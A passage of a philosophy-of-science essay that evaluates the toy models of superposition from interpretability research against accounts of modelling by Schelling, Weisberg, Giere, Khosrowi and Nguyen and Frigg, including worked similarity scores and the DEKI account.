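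The target of Schelling's model is a generic city. Schelling was looking for a way to explain an idea to students, and began moving crosses and noughts around on a sheet of paper. According to Elliott-Graves, a generic city has the same standing as a frictionless plane, which physicists reason about although none exists. Intersecting the properties of real cities to find what they have in common would have been pointless, because Schelling wasn't trying to describe them.

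The two uses carry different risks. In general use, a model that covers more systems tends to fit each one less well, because modellers have to leave out whatever is peculiar to a few. The model of exponential growth covers every population of organisms, but it fits only laboratory bacteria well, and only for a while. Scientists overgeneralise when they expect a model to fit many systems well even though it omits details that matter. Generic use avoids this trade-off because the model doesn't have to fit any particular system. The risk is that someone applies a generic model to many particular systems as if its results already covered them.

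A model developed for one system sometimes describes others. Physicists developed the Ising model to study how magnets lose their magnetism when heated, and it turned out to describe abrupt changes in many other materials. Elliott-Graves attributes this to the materials being alike in every respect that matters to the change. Ecosystems and cities usually aren't alike in this way.

Redwood Research's comment, which Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, suggests that many language models differ from the toy model in at least one way that matters. The toy model uses the ReLU as its activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its summed input. Many language models use smoother functions, and the phase diagrams depend on which function is used. Redwood concluded only that, in this toy model, some activation functions seem to induce more polysemanticity than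 others.

Tom McGrath's exact solution for two features in one dimension supports the same conclusion. McGrath found the expected loss for every possible pair of weights, not just for the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues thought natural. The calculation treats inputs where a feature is exactly zero separately from the rest, and it replaces the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. McGrath could then look for the lowest points of the loss surface without guessing where they were. One was the arrangement that averages the two values, which Elhage and colleagues had not realised was possible without correlated features.

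For equally important features, whether a dedicated dimension is ever the best use of the space also depends on a small detail of the design, whether the readout has a bias. Without biases, a network that gives the dimension to one of two equally important features outputs zero for the other, and its loss is p/3. The averaging arrangement then has the lower loss at every density, whereas with biases the two arrangements tie.

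McGrath also found that the loss surface sometimes has two low points, and that the lower one can be harder to reach in training because fewer starting weights lead to it. How a network arranges its features may therefore depend on its starting weights as well as on the features' sparsity and importance.

None of this threatens the generic claim that superposition can lower the loss when features are sparse, but it does affect what anyone can conclude about particular networks. In the toy models, superposition occurs only on one side of a sharp border. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest, as a reason for hope, that every network may have a regime without superposition, into which researchers might be able to push it. The evidence for this comes from generic use of the toy models. Yet the border moves with the activation function, and part of it is not sharp. The suggestion is defensible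 because it is hedged with "may", but there is little support for extending it to every network.

More experiments on toy networks would not supply that support. Schelling's result is also very robust, surviving changes in neighbourhood size, grid layout and the rules for moving. Weisberg and two colleagues even got segregation from agents who preferred neighbours unlike themselves. Elliott-Graves finds this suspicious, because a result that appears regardless of the agents' preferences may come from the design of the model. Further replications of the toy model would likewise show that its results are stable, but not whether they hold in a language model.

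### Aiming at a network that does not exist

Weisberg uses "hypothetical modelling" for the modelling of things that do not or cannot exist, such as perpetual motion machines. The imagined larger network, with a neuron for every feature, seems to be a target of this kind. The toy model depends on it, because the loss measures how far x′ is from the larger network's activations.

Such a network is easy to build for the synthetic data. If m equals n, W can give each feature its own axis, and with zero biases the output equals the input. Nobody has built such a network for photographs or text, and it may be impossible.

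Verreault-Julien (2022), in *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, explains why it is hard to see how a model can have a target that does not exist. On several accounts of representation, a model must refer to its target, and it cannot refer to something that does not exist. A model of a perpetual motion machine would then represent nothing, yet scientists plainly learn from such models. In his 2013 book, Weisberg first says that the targets of hypothetical models are "nothing at all" and then, more carefully, that they are possibilities. This gives scientists something to reason about, but it leaves open what a possibility is and how anyone could check a claim about one, since experiments can only be done on things that exist.

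Verreault-Julien argues that most of these models have actual targets. Scientists can use a model to reason about something other than what it depicts. *Animal Farm* depicts a farm run by pigs, but one of its targets is communism under Soviet rule. The physicist Richard Feynman described a ratchet that looks as if it could get endless work out of the random motion of molecules. He wanted to explain why the work a heat engine can do is limited, and heat engines exist. Patent examiners use the same physics when they reject designs for perpetual motion machines.

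Another of Verreault-Julien's cases is closer to the toy model. Economists have proved that an economy reaches a perfect balance of supply and demand if it satisfies certain conditions, though no actual economy satisfies all of them. They still use the balanced economy as a benchmark to find out how inefficient real markets are and why. The imagined larger network can also be a benchmark. It has no interference, so the errors a smaller network makes relative to it come from representing many features in few dimensions. The target would then be the smaller network, which exists or could exist, and the larger network would only be part of how the model depicts that target.

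This is a strong reason not to classify the toy model as hypothetical. Rejecting that classification also fits the aim of Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to explain polysemantic neurons that researchers had found in actual networks. To settle the matter, they would have needed to say whether they want to learn about the imagined network itself or only use it as a standard of comparison. Either way, they would also have needed to say how many features it has, because the comparison depends on that number.

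Verreault-Julien admits that the actual targets will often be fairly abstract, such as heat engines in general, but thinks they are still parts of the actual world. Elliott-Graves groups generic targets with hypothetical ones, as the comparison with the frictionless plane shows. The disagreement is less serious than it looks for superposition, because the trained toy networks are actual instances of it.

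Having no target would be more serious for the hypothesis that networks in practice simulate larger ones. If language models turned out not to do this, a toy model aimed at superposition in language models would have no target. One aimed at polysemantic neurons would keep its target, because those neurons would still exist and need another explanation. Verreault-Julien discusses a comparable case, James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled. There is no ether, so a model aimed at it has no target, but a model aimed at electricity and magnetism does have one, even if it gets some things about them wrong.

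### Studying the network without a target

Weisberg's example of a model with no target is John Conway's Game of Life. It consists of a grid of cells that don't stand for anything. Each cell is either alive or dead, and rules determine its next state, typically from the states of its neighbours. People who watch the game soon stop describing cells and start talking about "gliders", patterns that seem to travel across the grid although no cell moves. Weisberg thinks studying such models can teach people to notice things in real systems that they would otherwise have missed.

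The work on geometry has much of this character. Elhage and colleagues began with tables of weights and were soon describing pentagons and tetrahedra. Their measure of the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives gave some odd results. When five features share three dimensions, three of them form a triangle in a plane and receive 2/3 each, while the other two form an opposite pair along the line perpendicular to that plane and receive 1/2 each. One would expect some of them to receive 3/5 each. The fractions still add up to three dimensions, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, and no feature in the triangle interferes with one in the pair.

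In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues took a pentagon of five features, each with a density of 0.05, and made one of them rarer. The other four moved towards it and took some of its space. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped storing the fifth feature. Neither result depends on what the features stand for. Someone could study both as pure mathematics by specifying only the network, the data and the loss, which Elhage and colleagues did in full.

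*Toy Models of Superposition* gives another reason for studying the geometry, which is that if any of it carried over to real networks, it could greatly help us understand how those networks represent things. The paper distorts the pentagon to find out whether the regular shapes would still be a useful guide to real networks, where features were expected to be unequal. The Game of Life is different, because people don't play it to find gliders in a particular machine.

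The toy model may have become targetless along the way. Stuart and Kozlov (2025), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, use abstract art to explain how this can happen. A painter may start with a tree and leave out more and more detail. This is ordinary simplification as long as the picture is still of the tree. But at some point the painter may stop depicting the tree, and the lines and colours become the subject or come to represent something else. Stuart and Kozlov call this generative abstraction and argue that scientific modellers do it too. The interest of Elhage and colleagues shifted in the same way, from larger networks to the toy networks themselves.

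Once the toy model is no longer treated as a model of its first target, conclusions about that target need a different justification. According to Stuart and Kozlov, physicists can learn about a real pendulum from a model because they put accurate information about that pendulum into it. Elhage and colleagues got the regular shapes by assuming, for convenience, that features are independent and equally important. They did not take these assumptions from any network, so evidence that language models contain pentagons would have to come from language models themselves.

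### Whether one model can belong to several kinds

On Weisberg's view, a construal is part of a model, so one network with two construals is strictly speaking two models with the same structure. Elliott-Graves reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that no model is general or generic in itself, and that whether it counts as either depends on how people use it. On either view, different results from the toy model can belong to different kinds of modelling, so anyone who relies on a result has to supply the construal that goes with it.

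The right construal of a model depends partly on the question it is used to answer. Weisberg distinguishes asking how something could possibly happen from asking what would happen if conditions changed. A model can show how a mixed city could become segregated if it produces the right pattern, whatever produces that pattern in real cities. In the reply to critics, Weisberg says that whether the model's mechanism matches the real one carries no weight in this sort of modelling. Weisberg does require the mechanisms to match when the question is what would happen under new conditions.

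Elhage and colleagues ask both sorts of question. They ask how a single layer could contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, and answer with the absolute-value network, which contains both. They also report that superposition in the toy models is easy to remove by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the hidden layer's activations. Each network then stores fewer features and keeps them apart, but performs worse. Elhage and colleagues expect that researchers could extend this method to real networks, though not trivially. That prediction about the effect of changing a real network's training relies on real networks making the same trade-off between storing features and avoiding interference. A matching pattern of clean and polysemantic neurons is not enough to establish that they do.

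The other results divide in a similar way. The explanation of InceptionV1's later layers is a weak case of target-directed modelling. The account of why sparse features favour superposition is generic modelling, and the mixture of triangles and pairs needs no target. The suggestion that networks in practice simulate larger ones is a general claim with a hypothetical network as its benchmark. Evidence for one of these results does not automatically support another. InceptionV1 could, for example, fit the toy model's prediction about rare features perfectly and still contain no triangles.

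## Similarity accounts: what the toy model must share with its target

A network that fits the toy model's prediction about rare features but contains no triangles resembles the toy model in one respect but not another. Similarity accounts of representation start from partial matches like this. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that scientists use a model by claiming that it resembles its target in certain ways, and Weisberg later developed a formula for scoring that resemblance.

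### Respects and degrees

Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, argues that a model represents some aspect of the world only when a scientist uses it to do so for some purpose. Scientists often do this by picking out certain properties of the model and claiming that the target has similar ones. James Watson's original model of DNA was made of tin and cardboard, but the relevant similarity was in the arrangement of its parts, not their materials. The angles between the parts were not exactly the bonding angles that scientists later determined, but they were close enough to show that DNA is a double helix.

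The purpose affects which model to use. Someone who studies water flowing through pipes does best to treat the water as a continuous fluid, while someone who studies Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles suspended in water, has to treat the water as a collection of molecules. Giere sees no conflict between the two models. In the same way, the toy model and the absolute-value network could represent different parts of one transformer.

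Giere calls the claim that links a model to a target a theoretical hypothesis. Its general form, which Toon (2012) quotes from Giere's earlier work in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, is that an identifiable real system is similar to a designated model "in indicated respects and degrees". For example, the positions and velocities of the earth and moon are very close to those in a Newtonian model of two particles that attract each other. A theoretical hypothesis for the toy model might be that the residual stream after the tenth layer of a certain language model resembles the toy model in storing at least twice as many features as it has dimensions. This hypothesis specifies a system, a respect and a degree. Elhage and colleagues give respects when they list the results they expect to generalize, but they don't specify a particular language model or any degrees.

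Including the user in the account solves two problems that Nguyen and Frigg raise for the simplest similarity view, on which a model represents whatever it resembles. If one thing resembles another, the second usually resembles the first, but nobody uses GPT-3 to represent a network with four adjustable numbers. The simplest view also rules out misrepresentation, because a model that failed to resemble its target would not represent it at all. For Giere, a theoretical hypothesis can be false, so if the language model stored fewer features than it has dimensions, the toy model would still represent it, but wrongly.

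Toon doubts that a hypothesis of this sort is enough for representation. Suppose a customer inspects one car in a showroom, learns that another came off the same production line, and concludes that the second has the same engine size and top speed. The customer claims that the cars are similar in order to learn something, but neither car represents the other. Likewise, someone who has found a pentagon in one toy network may expect a pentagon in another trained from different starting weights, without using either as a model of the other. Toon thinks that a model must at least refer to its target, and that its users must also interpret its properties in the right way.

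Toon points out another difficulty. A theoretical hypothesis is a statement, and its terms have to refer to something. Watson's hypothesis depended on the existence of base pairs. In the hypothesis about the residual stream, the doubtful term is "feature", which has no agreed definition for language models. Two researchers could therefore accept the same hypothesis and mean different things by it.

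### Weisberg's formula

Giere didn't think scientists needed an objective measure of similarity. Other philosophers had dismissed similarity because nobody could define it. Nelson Goodman asked which two of a green square, a red square and a red circle are most alike, and there is no obvious answer. W. V. O. Quine called the notion "logically repugnant" because it was hard to analyze in more basic terms.

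*Getting Serious About Similarity* (Weisberg 2012) offers such an analysis, based on the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who compared lists of properties. Each property that two things share makes them more similar, and each property that only one of them has makes them less so. Properties that only the first thing has can carry a different weight from those that only the second has, so the result can depend on the direction of the comparison. Earlier psychologists had treated things as points in a space, with similar things close together, as when colours are placed by lightness, hue and saturation. Tversky compared properties instead because distance is the same in both directions, but his subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

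Weisberg applies this to a model and its target, and separates attributes from mechanisms. Attributes are states and patterns, such as the segregated clusters in Schelling's model. Mechanisms are the rules that produce them, such as the agents' preferences and the rule for moving. In the reply to critics, Weisberg gives the full formula:

similarity = [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ)] / [θf(Mₐ∩Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ∩Tₘ) + αf(Mₐ−Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ−Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ−Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ−Mₘ)]

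The comparison starts from a set Δ of properties that the modeller considers relevant. Weisberg calls these properties features, in a different sense from the features that a neural network stores. Of the properties in Δ, Mₐ contains the model's attributes and Mₘ its mechanisms, while Tₐ and Tₘ contain those of the target. Mₐ∩Tₐ contains the attributes that the model and target share, Mₐ−Tₐ those that only the model has, and Tₐ−Mₐ those that only the target has. The notation works the same way for mechanisms.

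The function f turns a set of properties into a number. In the simplest case it counts them, but it can also give important properties more weight. The six Greek letters are weights on whole groups: θ and ρ on properties the model and target share, α and β on properties only the model has, and γ and δ on properties only the target has. The score is 1 if the two share every property in Δ and 0 if they share none.

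In principle f could assign a separate value to every combination of properties. Twelve properties have 4,096 combinations, and no scientist could say how much each one matters. Weisberg therefore assumes that the weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its members, which leaves twelve values to choose.

### The toy model and a transformer

The toy model is a trained network like its possible targets, and both have weights, activations and a loss. So philosophers' common objection that an abstract mathematical model can't resemble a physical target largely doesn't apply to it. The objection fits an equation for a pendulum, for example, which has no length and takes no time to swing.

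The table compares the toy model with the residual stream of a transformer language model. The choice of properties is only illustrative, and the third shared attribute assumes that language models use superposition.

| | Attributes | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (4) | Features correspond to directions; most features are zero on a given input; there are more features than dimensions | Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss |
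| Toy model only (3) | Features are independent; all features are equally sparse | The task is to rebuild the input |
| Transformer only (5) | Features are correlated; some features are much rarer than others | The task is to predict the next token; attention moves information between positions; many layers write to the same vector |

The task is listed under mechanisms because it determines the loss, and therefore how training changes the weights. If every property counts equally, the score is 4/(4 + 3 + 5) = 4/12, or 0.33. If the modeller sets γ and δ to zero, the toy model's omissions, such as attention and further layers, no longer count against it, and the score rises to 4/(4 + 3) = 4/7, or 0.57, even though neither network has changed.

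The score also depends on how the modeller words the list. Three of the differences appear twice, once for each network: independent features against correlated ones, equal sparsity against unequal, and rebuilding the input against predicting the next token. If the modeller entered only the toy model's side of each, the bottom row would have two properties instead of five, and the equal-weight score would be 4/9, or 0.44. Weisberg accepts that no context-free rule determines what belongs in Δ. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list.

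With the list and weights fixed, the formula can show whether a change to the model brings it closer to the target. The version that Prieto and colleagues trained on words from Wikipedia has correlated features that differ in how often they occur. It therefore shares six of the listed properties with the transformer, has one that the transformer lacks, and lacks three that the transformer has. Its equal-weight score is 6/10, or 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the original. Weisberg counts measuring similarity by degree as an advantage over accounts that require a model to have exactly its target's structure, since on those accounts a model either fits or doesn't.

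### How the purpose sets the weights

For Weisberg, choosing the target settles which properties go into Δ, and the kind of modelling settles how much each group of them counts. In how-possibly modelling, which asks only how something could happen, mismatched mechanisms count for nothing, so the formula reduces to the shared attributes divided by all the attributes of the model. *Simulation and Similarity* also describes weights for modelling that aims at the right mechanism and for minimal modelling, which tries to isolate a core cause. Applied to the same twelve properties, these purposes give quite different scores:

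| Purpose | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the target completely | Everything | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Show how the pattern could arise | Shared attributes, and attributes the model adds | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Get the mechanism right | Shared, added and missing mechanisms | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Isolate a core cause | Shared mechanisms, and everything the model adds | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Weisberg's account requires matching mechanisms for the prediction that a penalty on the loss would reduce superposition in real networks. The relevant score is therefore 0.20. The only shared mechanism is that training lowers a loss, which is true of nearly every neural network. The higher score of 0.60 supports only the claim that superposition could arise in this way.

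Even that support is easy to get, because the how-possibly score ignores attributes of the target that the model leaves out. A model with a single attribute would score 1 if the target shared it. A high how-possibly score means little unless the model reproduces several attributes that were hard to reproduce together.

Within each group, some properties may matter more than others. Ideally, a well-developed theory determines which, as fluid mechanics does for a model ship. Weisberg admits that many sciences have no such theory and that scientists can then reasonably disagree. Suppose one researcher counts superposition five times as heavily as any other property, because superposition is what the toy model is for. With all other weights equal, the score is 8/16, or 0.50. Another gives attention that weight instead, because language models depend on it, and gets 4/16, or 0.25. The formula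 doesn't settle who is right, but the researchers can see from it that they disagree about what matters and not about how either network works.

### Compressed sensing and neural codes

The toy model resembles several things that Elhage and colleagues did not build it to study. One is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero entries from a smaller number of measurements. A compressed-sensing system with a fixed set of measurements, tested on the toy model's synthetic data, would have six of the seven properties that the table lists for the toy model, all except training, and none of the five that only the transformer has. With equal weights, it scores 6/7, or 0.86. Its method of recovery may be far more powerful than the toy model's, but adding that difference to the list lowers the score only to 6/8, or 0.75. Both scores are more than twice the transformer's.

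The resemblance is close enough for a theorem to carry over. If at most k of n entries are nonzero, then in various settings a system can recover them from m measurements only if m is at least some constant times k log(n/k). In the toy model, about pn features are active at once, where p is the density. Substituting pn for k gives a minimum for m proportional to np log(1/p). The toy model has to solve a similar problem with weaker means, a single linear step followed by a ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues use this minimum to derive an upper limit on superposition. If the unknown constant is 1, the limit is about 4 features per dimension at a density of 0.1, 22 at 0.01 and 145 at 0.001.

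At a fixed density, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Both fields also have sharp borders, but in compressed sensing these concern recovery of the whole list and become truly sharp only as the number of dimensions grows without limit, whereas Elhage and colleagues looked at single features. They call the parallel "suspicious" but don't explain it.

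Neuroscientists also study how groups of neurons encode things. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with four shapes in four colours, which makes sixteen possible objects. A brain could use sixteen neurons, one for each object, or eight, four for shapes and four for colours. It could also use only four, since four neurons, each on or off, have sixteen possible patterns. Neuroscientists may call both of the smaller codes distributed, but only the four-neuron code corresponds to superposition, because it represents eight shapes and colours with four neurons.

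As in the toy model, how far a brain can compress its code depends on how often the things it represents occur together. Someone can reach for only one of several widely spaced objects at a time, so the plans for reaching each object could share many neurons without interfering. Fine and coarse visual patterns can't share neurons as heavily, because visual noise contains patterns of every size at once.

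Resemblance does not determine what a model is about. If it did, the toy model would be about compressed sensing more than transformers, because it resembles compressed sensing more closely. Nguyen and Frigg make the general point with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn a picture of him, however good the likeness.

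Giere replies that the scientist chooses the target. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing to learn about the toy model, but they don't expect the toy model to be useful for recovering sparse signals, so they are not using it to represent compressed sensing. This is a good reply, but it gives similarity a smaller role. Giere says that exploiting similarities is probably not the only way to represent something with a model. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that the user's intentions make a model a representation, and that similarity is at most a standard of accuracy or a style of representing.

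The formula measures how well the toy model fits a target once someone has chosen that target and set the weights. Scoring 0.33 for transformers and 0.86 for compressed sensing is no reason to change the toy model's target, just as a model ship still represents a liner even if it looks more like a bath toy.

### When two networks share a property

Even after choosing a target, someone has to decide what counts as sharing a property. In *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, Khosrowi (2018) considers three possibilities: the properties could be identical, close on some numerical scale, or merely similar, and finds that none of these works for every property.

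Requiring a model and its target to have identical properties is too strict. A toy network whose features have a density of 0.050 would not share that property with a language model whose features have a density of 0.048. Since nearly all models simplify, many good ones would get low similarity scores. Weisberg replies that a property can be a range. Any measured number is already a range, because 0.100 usually means something between about 0.095 and 0.104.

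But someone has to decide how wide the range should be. Engineers who test a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel may know from aerodynamics how accurate its shape must be to predict when the real plane will stall. Khosrowi contrasts this with models of financial markets, in which simulated traders learn from experience. No theory specifies how closely their learning speed must match that of real traders. Anyone who knew would already have much of the understanding the model was meant to provide.

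The toy model has a theory of this kind for its simplest case, and the theory shows that no single tolerance is right for all densities. With two equally important features and one dimension, the border between sharing the dimension and dedicating it to one feature is at a density of about 0.57. Densities of 0.10 and 0.20 therefore lead to the same arrangement, but 0.55 and 0.60, which are closer together, lead to different ones. A tolerance of 0.05 can be too strict or too loose, depending on how near the density is to the border. Nobody knows whether a language model has a corresponding border, or where it would be.

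Properties can also depend on one another. A common feature with a density of 0.5 should share a dimension with an equally important rare feature, but not with one that is only a tenth as important. A toy network with the right density but the wrong importance would predict the wrong arrangement, yet the formula would still count its density as a match. Khosrowi notes the same problem in market models, where a perfect match in learning speed may be useless if the traders' attitudes to risk are implausible. Weisberg allows modellers to combine interdependent properties into one, or to drop the assumption that weights add. Here the combined property could be having density and importance on the same side of the border, but that again requires knowing where the border is.

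Some properties have no numerical scale. The circle of months in Prieto and colleagues' network and the pentagon in the toy model are both evenly spaced arrangements in a plane, but they have different causes. The pentagon keeps interference low between independent features, while the circle reflects the fact that neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. Whether they share a property depends on whether the modeller cares about the shape or its cause. Saying that they share a property if they are similar enough also explains similarity by similarity, which Weisberg wanted to avoid.

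Khosrowi's solution is to allow different standards for different properties. For the toy model, having more features than dimensions is a yes-or-no matter, so the standard should be identity. Densities should be numerically close. For mechanisms, similarity at some level of abstraction may be the strictest standard available, so in the worked example the modeller has to decide whether "training lowers a loss" is too abstract to count. The modeller has to fix these standards before looking at the result. Otherwise, they could call a property shared just because the model made a correct prediction, and then the shared property couldn't explain why the prediction was correct.

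### Scoring a target whose features are unknown

Filling in the transformer's side of the table requires knowing the transformer's properties, but nobody has a list of its features. The number of features per dimension, which most people would want to compare, is therefore the hardest property to fill in.

One response is to leave the target's hidden properties out of the similarity score. In *Simulation and Similarity*, Weisberg wants scores to reflect judgments that scientists can make, not hidden properties of the target. Researchers can check how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, or how much the loss rises when they penalise activity in a layer. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they compared the toy models' predictions with observations of polysemantic neurons. But a rotation can also make neurons polysemantic, so the toy model could score high on such observations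 even if it was wrong about the cause of polysemanticity.

Alternatively, researchers can try to find the features with sparse coding, a family of methods that search a layer's activations for a set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had some early success with such a method on toy models, where they could compare the results with the known features. Researchers have nothing comparable to check against in a language model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a language model trained to have no superposition could help, even if it performed badly, because researchers could read its features directly and use them as a reference for ordinary models. Weisberg's account allows for such discoveries, since the contents of Δ may change as scientists learn more about a target.

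Until someone counts the transformer's features, the modeller can calculate the score both ways. If the transformer turned out to have no more features than dimensions, superposition would move from the shared row to the toy model's row. With equal weights, the score would fall only from 0.33 to 0.25. For a researcher who weights superposition five times as heavily as any other property, it would fall from 0.50 to 3/16, or 0.19. The more heavily someone weights superposition, the more the score depends on the feature count.

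## The DEKI account: denotation, exemplification, key and imputation

Weisberg's formula compares a model's properties directly with its target's, but scientists often convert a model's property before attributing it to the target. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude worked out how to do this for ships. As Nguyen and Frigg explain, a hull meets resistance from friction with the water and from making waves. Froude measured a model's total resistance in a towing tank and subtracted the friction, which he calculated with a formula from earlier experiments on planks. The remainder was the model's wave-making resistance. He multiplied this by the ratio of the ship's displacement (the amount of water a floating hull pushes aside) to the model's to get the ship's wave-making resistance.

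The speeds have to differ too. A ship and its model make the same wave pattern only if the ratio of their speeds equals the square root of the ratio of their lengths. A 1:100 model therefore has to move at a tenth of the ship's speed. Its displacement is a millionth of the ship's, so each newton of wave-making resistance on the model corresponds to a million newtons on the ship.

Nguyen and Frigg built their account of representation around such conversions. They call it DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation.

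### Representing something as something

The account comes from the philosophy of art, where Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin asked how a picture can represent its subject as something. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The Turn of the Valve*, give the example of a caricature that shows Winston Churchill as a bulldog. The caricature refers to Churchill, as the name "Winston" does, a relation called denotation. But a name doesn't show Churchill as anything. The caricature is also a bulldog-picture, and it displays traits of bulldogs, such as aggressiveness and relentlessness. Whoever uses it to represent Churchill ascribes those traits to him.

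What a picture portrays is independent of what it denotes. A unicorn-picture denotes nothing, because there are no unicorns, and in Dutch still lifes a snail-picture denotes humility. Goodman and Elgin therefore distinguish, for any subject Z, a Z-representation, which portrays a Z, from a representation of a Z, which denotes one. Nguyen and Frigg mention that the Chicago police have used epidemiological models to study crime, so an epidemic-representation can be a representation of crime.

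A sample exemplifies a property by having it and referring to it, as a paint card does with its colour. The card is also rectangular, but it doesn't refer to its shape in a paint shop, though it might in a geometry class. Frigg and Nguyen say that something exemplifies a property in a given context if it has the property, the context makes the property relevant, and people in that context can find out about it. A card too small to see wouldn't exemplify its colour in a paint shop, because customers couldn't tell what the colour was.

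### Turning pipes into an economy

A scientific model need not look like anything in particular, so something other than appearance must make it a Z-representation. Frigg and Nguyen's main example is a machine by the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn, in which water flows through pipes and valves between tanks. The central bank of Guatemala bought one, and Frigg and Nguyen imagine the bank's economists using it in 1953, when an American company has threatened to stop buying Guatemalan gum. They close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, the water rises in the tank marked "surplus balances", and the interest rate drops.

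A model is an object together with an interpretation. The interpretation of the Phillips-Newlyn machine pairs its properties one to one with properties of an economy and sets a scale for each quantity. For an early version, Phillips let one cubic inch of water stand for a hundred tons of a commodity. A model is a Z-representation whether or not it has a target, so the machine would have been an economy-representation even if no bank had bought one. If the tanks stood for schools and the water for students, the same machine would be an education-system-representation.

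The machine contains no money, so it cannot literally have a falling national income. It has one only under the interpretation, because the flow of water that stands for income falls. Frigg and Nguyen allow a model to exemplify properties it has in this indirect way.

### The four conditions

Let M be a model that consists of an object X and an interpretation I, and let T be a target. According to Nguyen and Frigg, M represents T if and only if four conditions hold:

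1. M denotes T. In some cases, parts of M also denote parts of T.
2. M exemplifies properties Z₁, …, Zₘ, which it may have literally or only under I.
3. M comes with a key K that associates these properties with a second set, Y₁, …, Yₗ.
4. M imputes at least one property from the second set to T.

Strictly speaking, the person who uses the model does the imputing. In the Guatemalan case, the machine denotes the country's economy and exemplifies, say, an interest rate of 5 per cent. The machine had a margin of error, so Frigg and Nguyen suppose that the economists used a key that turns an exact figure into a range of plus or minus 4 per cent of that figure. The economists would then impute to Guatemala an interest rate between 4.8 and 5.2 per cent.

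The interpretation, which is easy to confuse with the key, connects the water to the economy in the model. The key then connects that economy to Guatemala. Weisberg's construal has no such intermediate stage, because its assignment links parts of the model directly to parts of the target.

None of the four conditions requires the imputed properties to be true of the target. If Guatemala's interest rate was really 7 per cent, the machine still represented the Guatemalan economy, but inaccurately.

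### What the toy model denotes

To apply DEKI to the toy model, we can take the trained network, with its data and loss, as the object. Part of the interpretation is trivial, because weights stand for weights and activations for activations, just as the bow of a model ship stands for a bow. But Elhage and colleagues interpret the entries of the input vector as neurons of an imagined larger network, while Prieto and colleagues interpret theirs as words in a text. Similar networks can therefore be Z-representations of different kinds, regardless of what they denote.

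Frigg and Nguyen leave open what makes a model denote its target, but they suggest that a model's denotation often comes from language. On a map of New York, a dot with "Grand Central Terminal" written next to it denotes whatever those words denote. Likewise, once economists use the water machine this way, it denotes whatever the phrase "Guatemalan economy" denotes.

The toy model can borrow denotation from each of the phrases that Elhage and colleagues use for its targets. When they use it to explain the later layers of InceptionV1, it denotes InceptionV1, and when they write about real neural networks in general, it denotes those. DEKI allows a model to represent different targets on different occasions, just as the name "Springfield" denotes different towns in different conversations. But each target may need a separate key, because a conversion that works for a layer of InceptionV1 may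 not work for a language model.

If a model borrows its denotation from language, unclear language leaves its target unclear. Frigg and Nguyen accept that a model can denote a whole class, as a model of methane denotes all methane molecules. Chemists can tell which molecules those are without consulting the model. "All networks that use superposition" would be a much less clear target, because nobody can yet tell which networks belong to that class. "All transformer language models" is clearer, though it leaves open which part of a transformer the hidden vector h denotes.

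The toy model could also denote superposition itself rather than the networks that have it. Frigg and Nguyen compare models with predicates such as "red", which on some views denote all red things and on others the property of redness. Denoting the property fits what Elliott-Graves calls generic use. Elhage and colleagues' wording allows either choice, so a user has to make it. (Inferentialists dispute that a model needs to denote anything in the first place.)

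### What the toy model exemplifies

The toy network literally has superposition, unlike the water machine, which contains no money. The network stores five entries of its input in two dimensions, and this is true without any interpretation. Frigg and Nguyen recognise other models of this sort, such as a model of DNA that is itself helical.

The network literally stores only entries of a synthetic vector, though. It has never received a photograph or a sentence, so it stores curve detectors or mentions of Martin Luther King only under the interpretation. The experiments establish superposition of features in the sense of vector entries, while a claim that the result transfers to language models concerns features in a sense closer to curve detectors or mentions of King.

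The toy network has many properties that it doesn't exemplify. For example, its hidden axes point in arbitrary directions, and nobody treats those directions as a finding. The network does exemplify superposition, which is relevant because Elhage and colleagues set out to discover whether it could occur, and which they could observe because they knew every feature. It also exemplifies the pentagons, since they measured and drew them.

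The toy model exemplifies pentagons even though Elhage and colleagues doubt that real networks contain them. This is consistent on the DEKI account, which separates whether a property is a result of the model from whether it carries over to the target. Only the key determines what carries over. The intended scope in Weisberg's construal separates these two questions less clearly.

Exemplification requires that people be able to find out about the property, which also explains why researchers study the toy network first. A model ship exemplifies its resistance in a towing tank but not, as Nguyen and Frigg point out, in a travel agent's window, where nobody can measure it. A language model may have a lot of superposition, but it is a poor sample for learning about it without a list of the model's features.

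### Three keys for one threshold

The simplest key is the identity key, which leaves every property unchanged. Applied to the toy model's threshold of 4/7, it produces a precise claim that hardly anyone would defend: in a language model, two equally important features share a dimension if each is active on less than 4/7 of inputs, and otherwise one of them occupies the dimension alone.

One reason is that 4/7 depends on the arbitrary choice of a uniform distribution for the feature values. Suppose the values of active features follow some other distribution, with mean μ and mean square s. Let k be the mean square of the smaller of two such values. For features of density p, sharing the dimension in opposite directions then costs 2kp², and giving the dimension to one feature costs sp − μ²p². Sharing has the lower loss if

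p < s / (2k + μ²)

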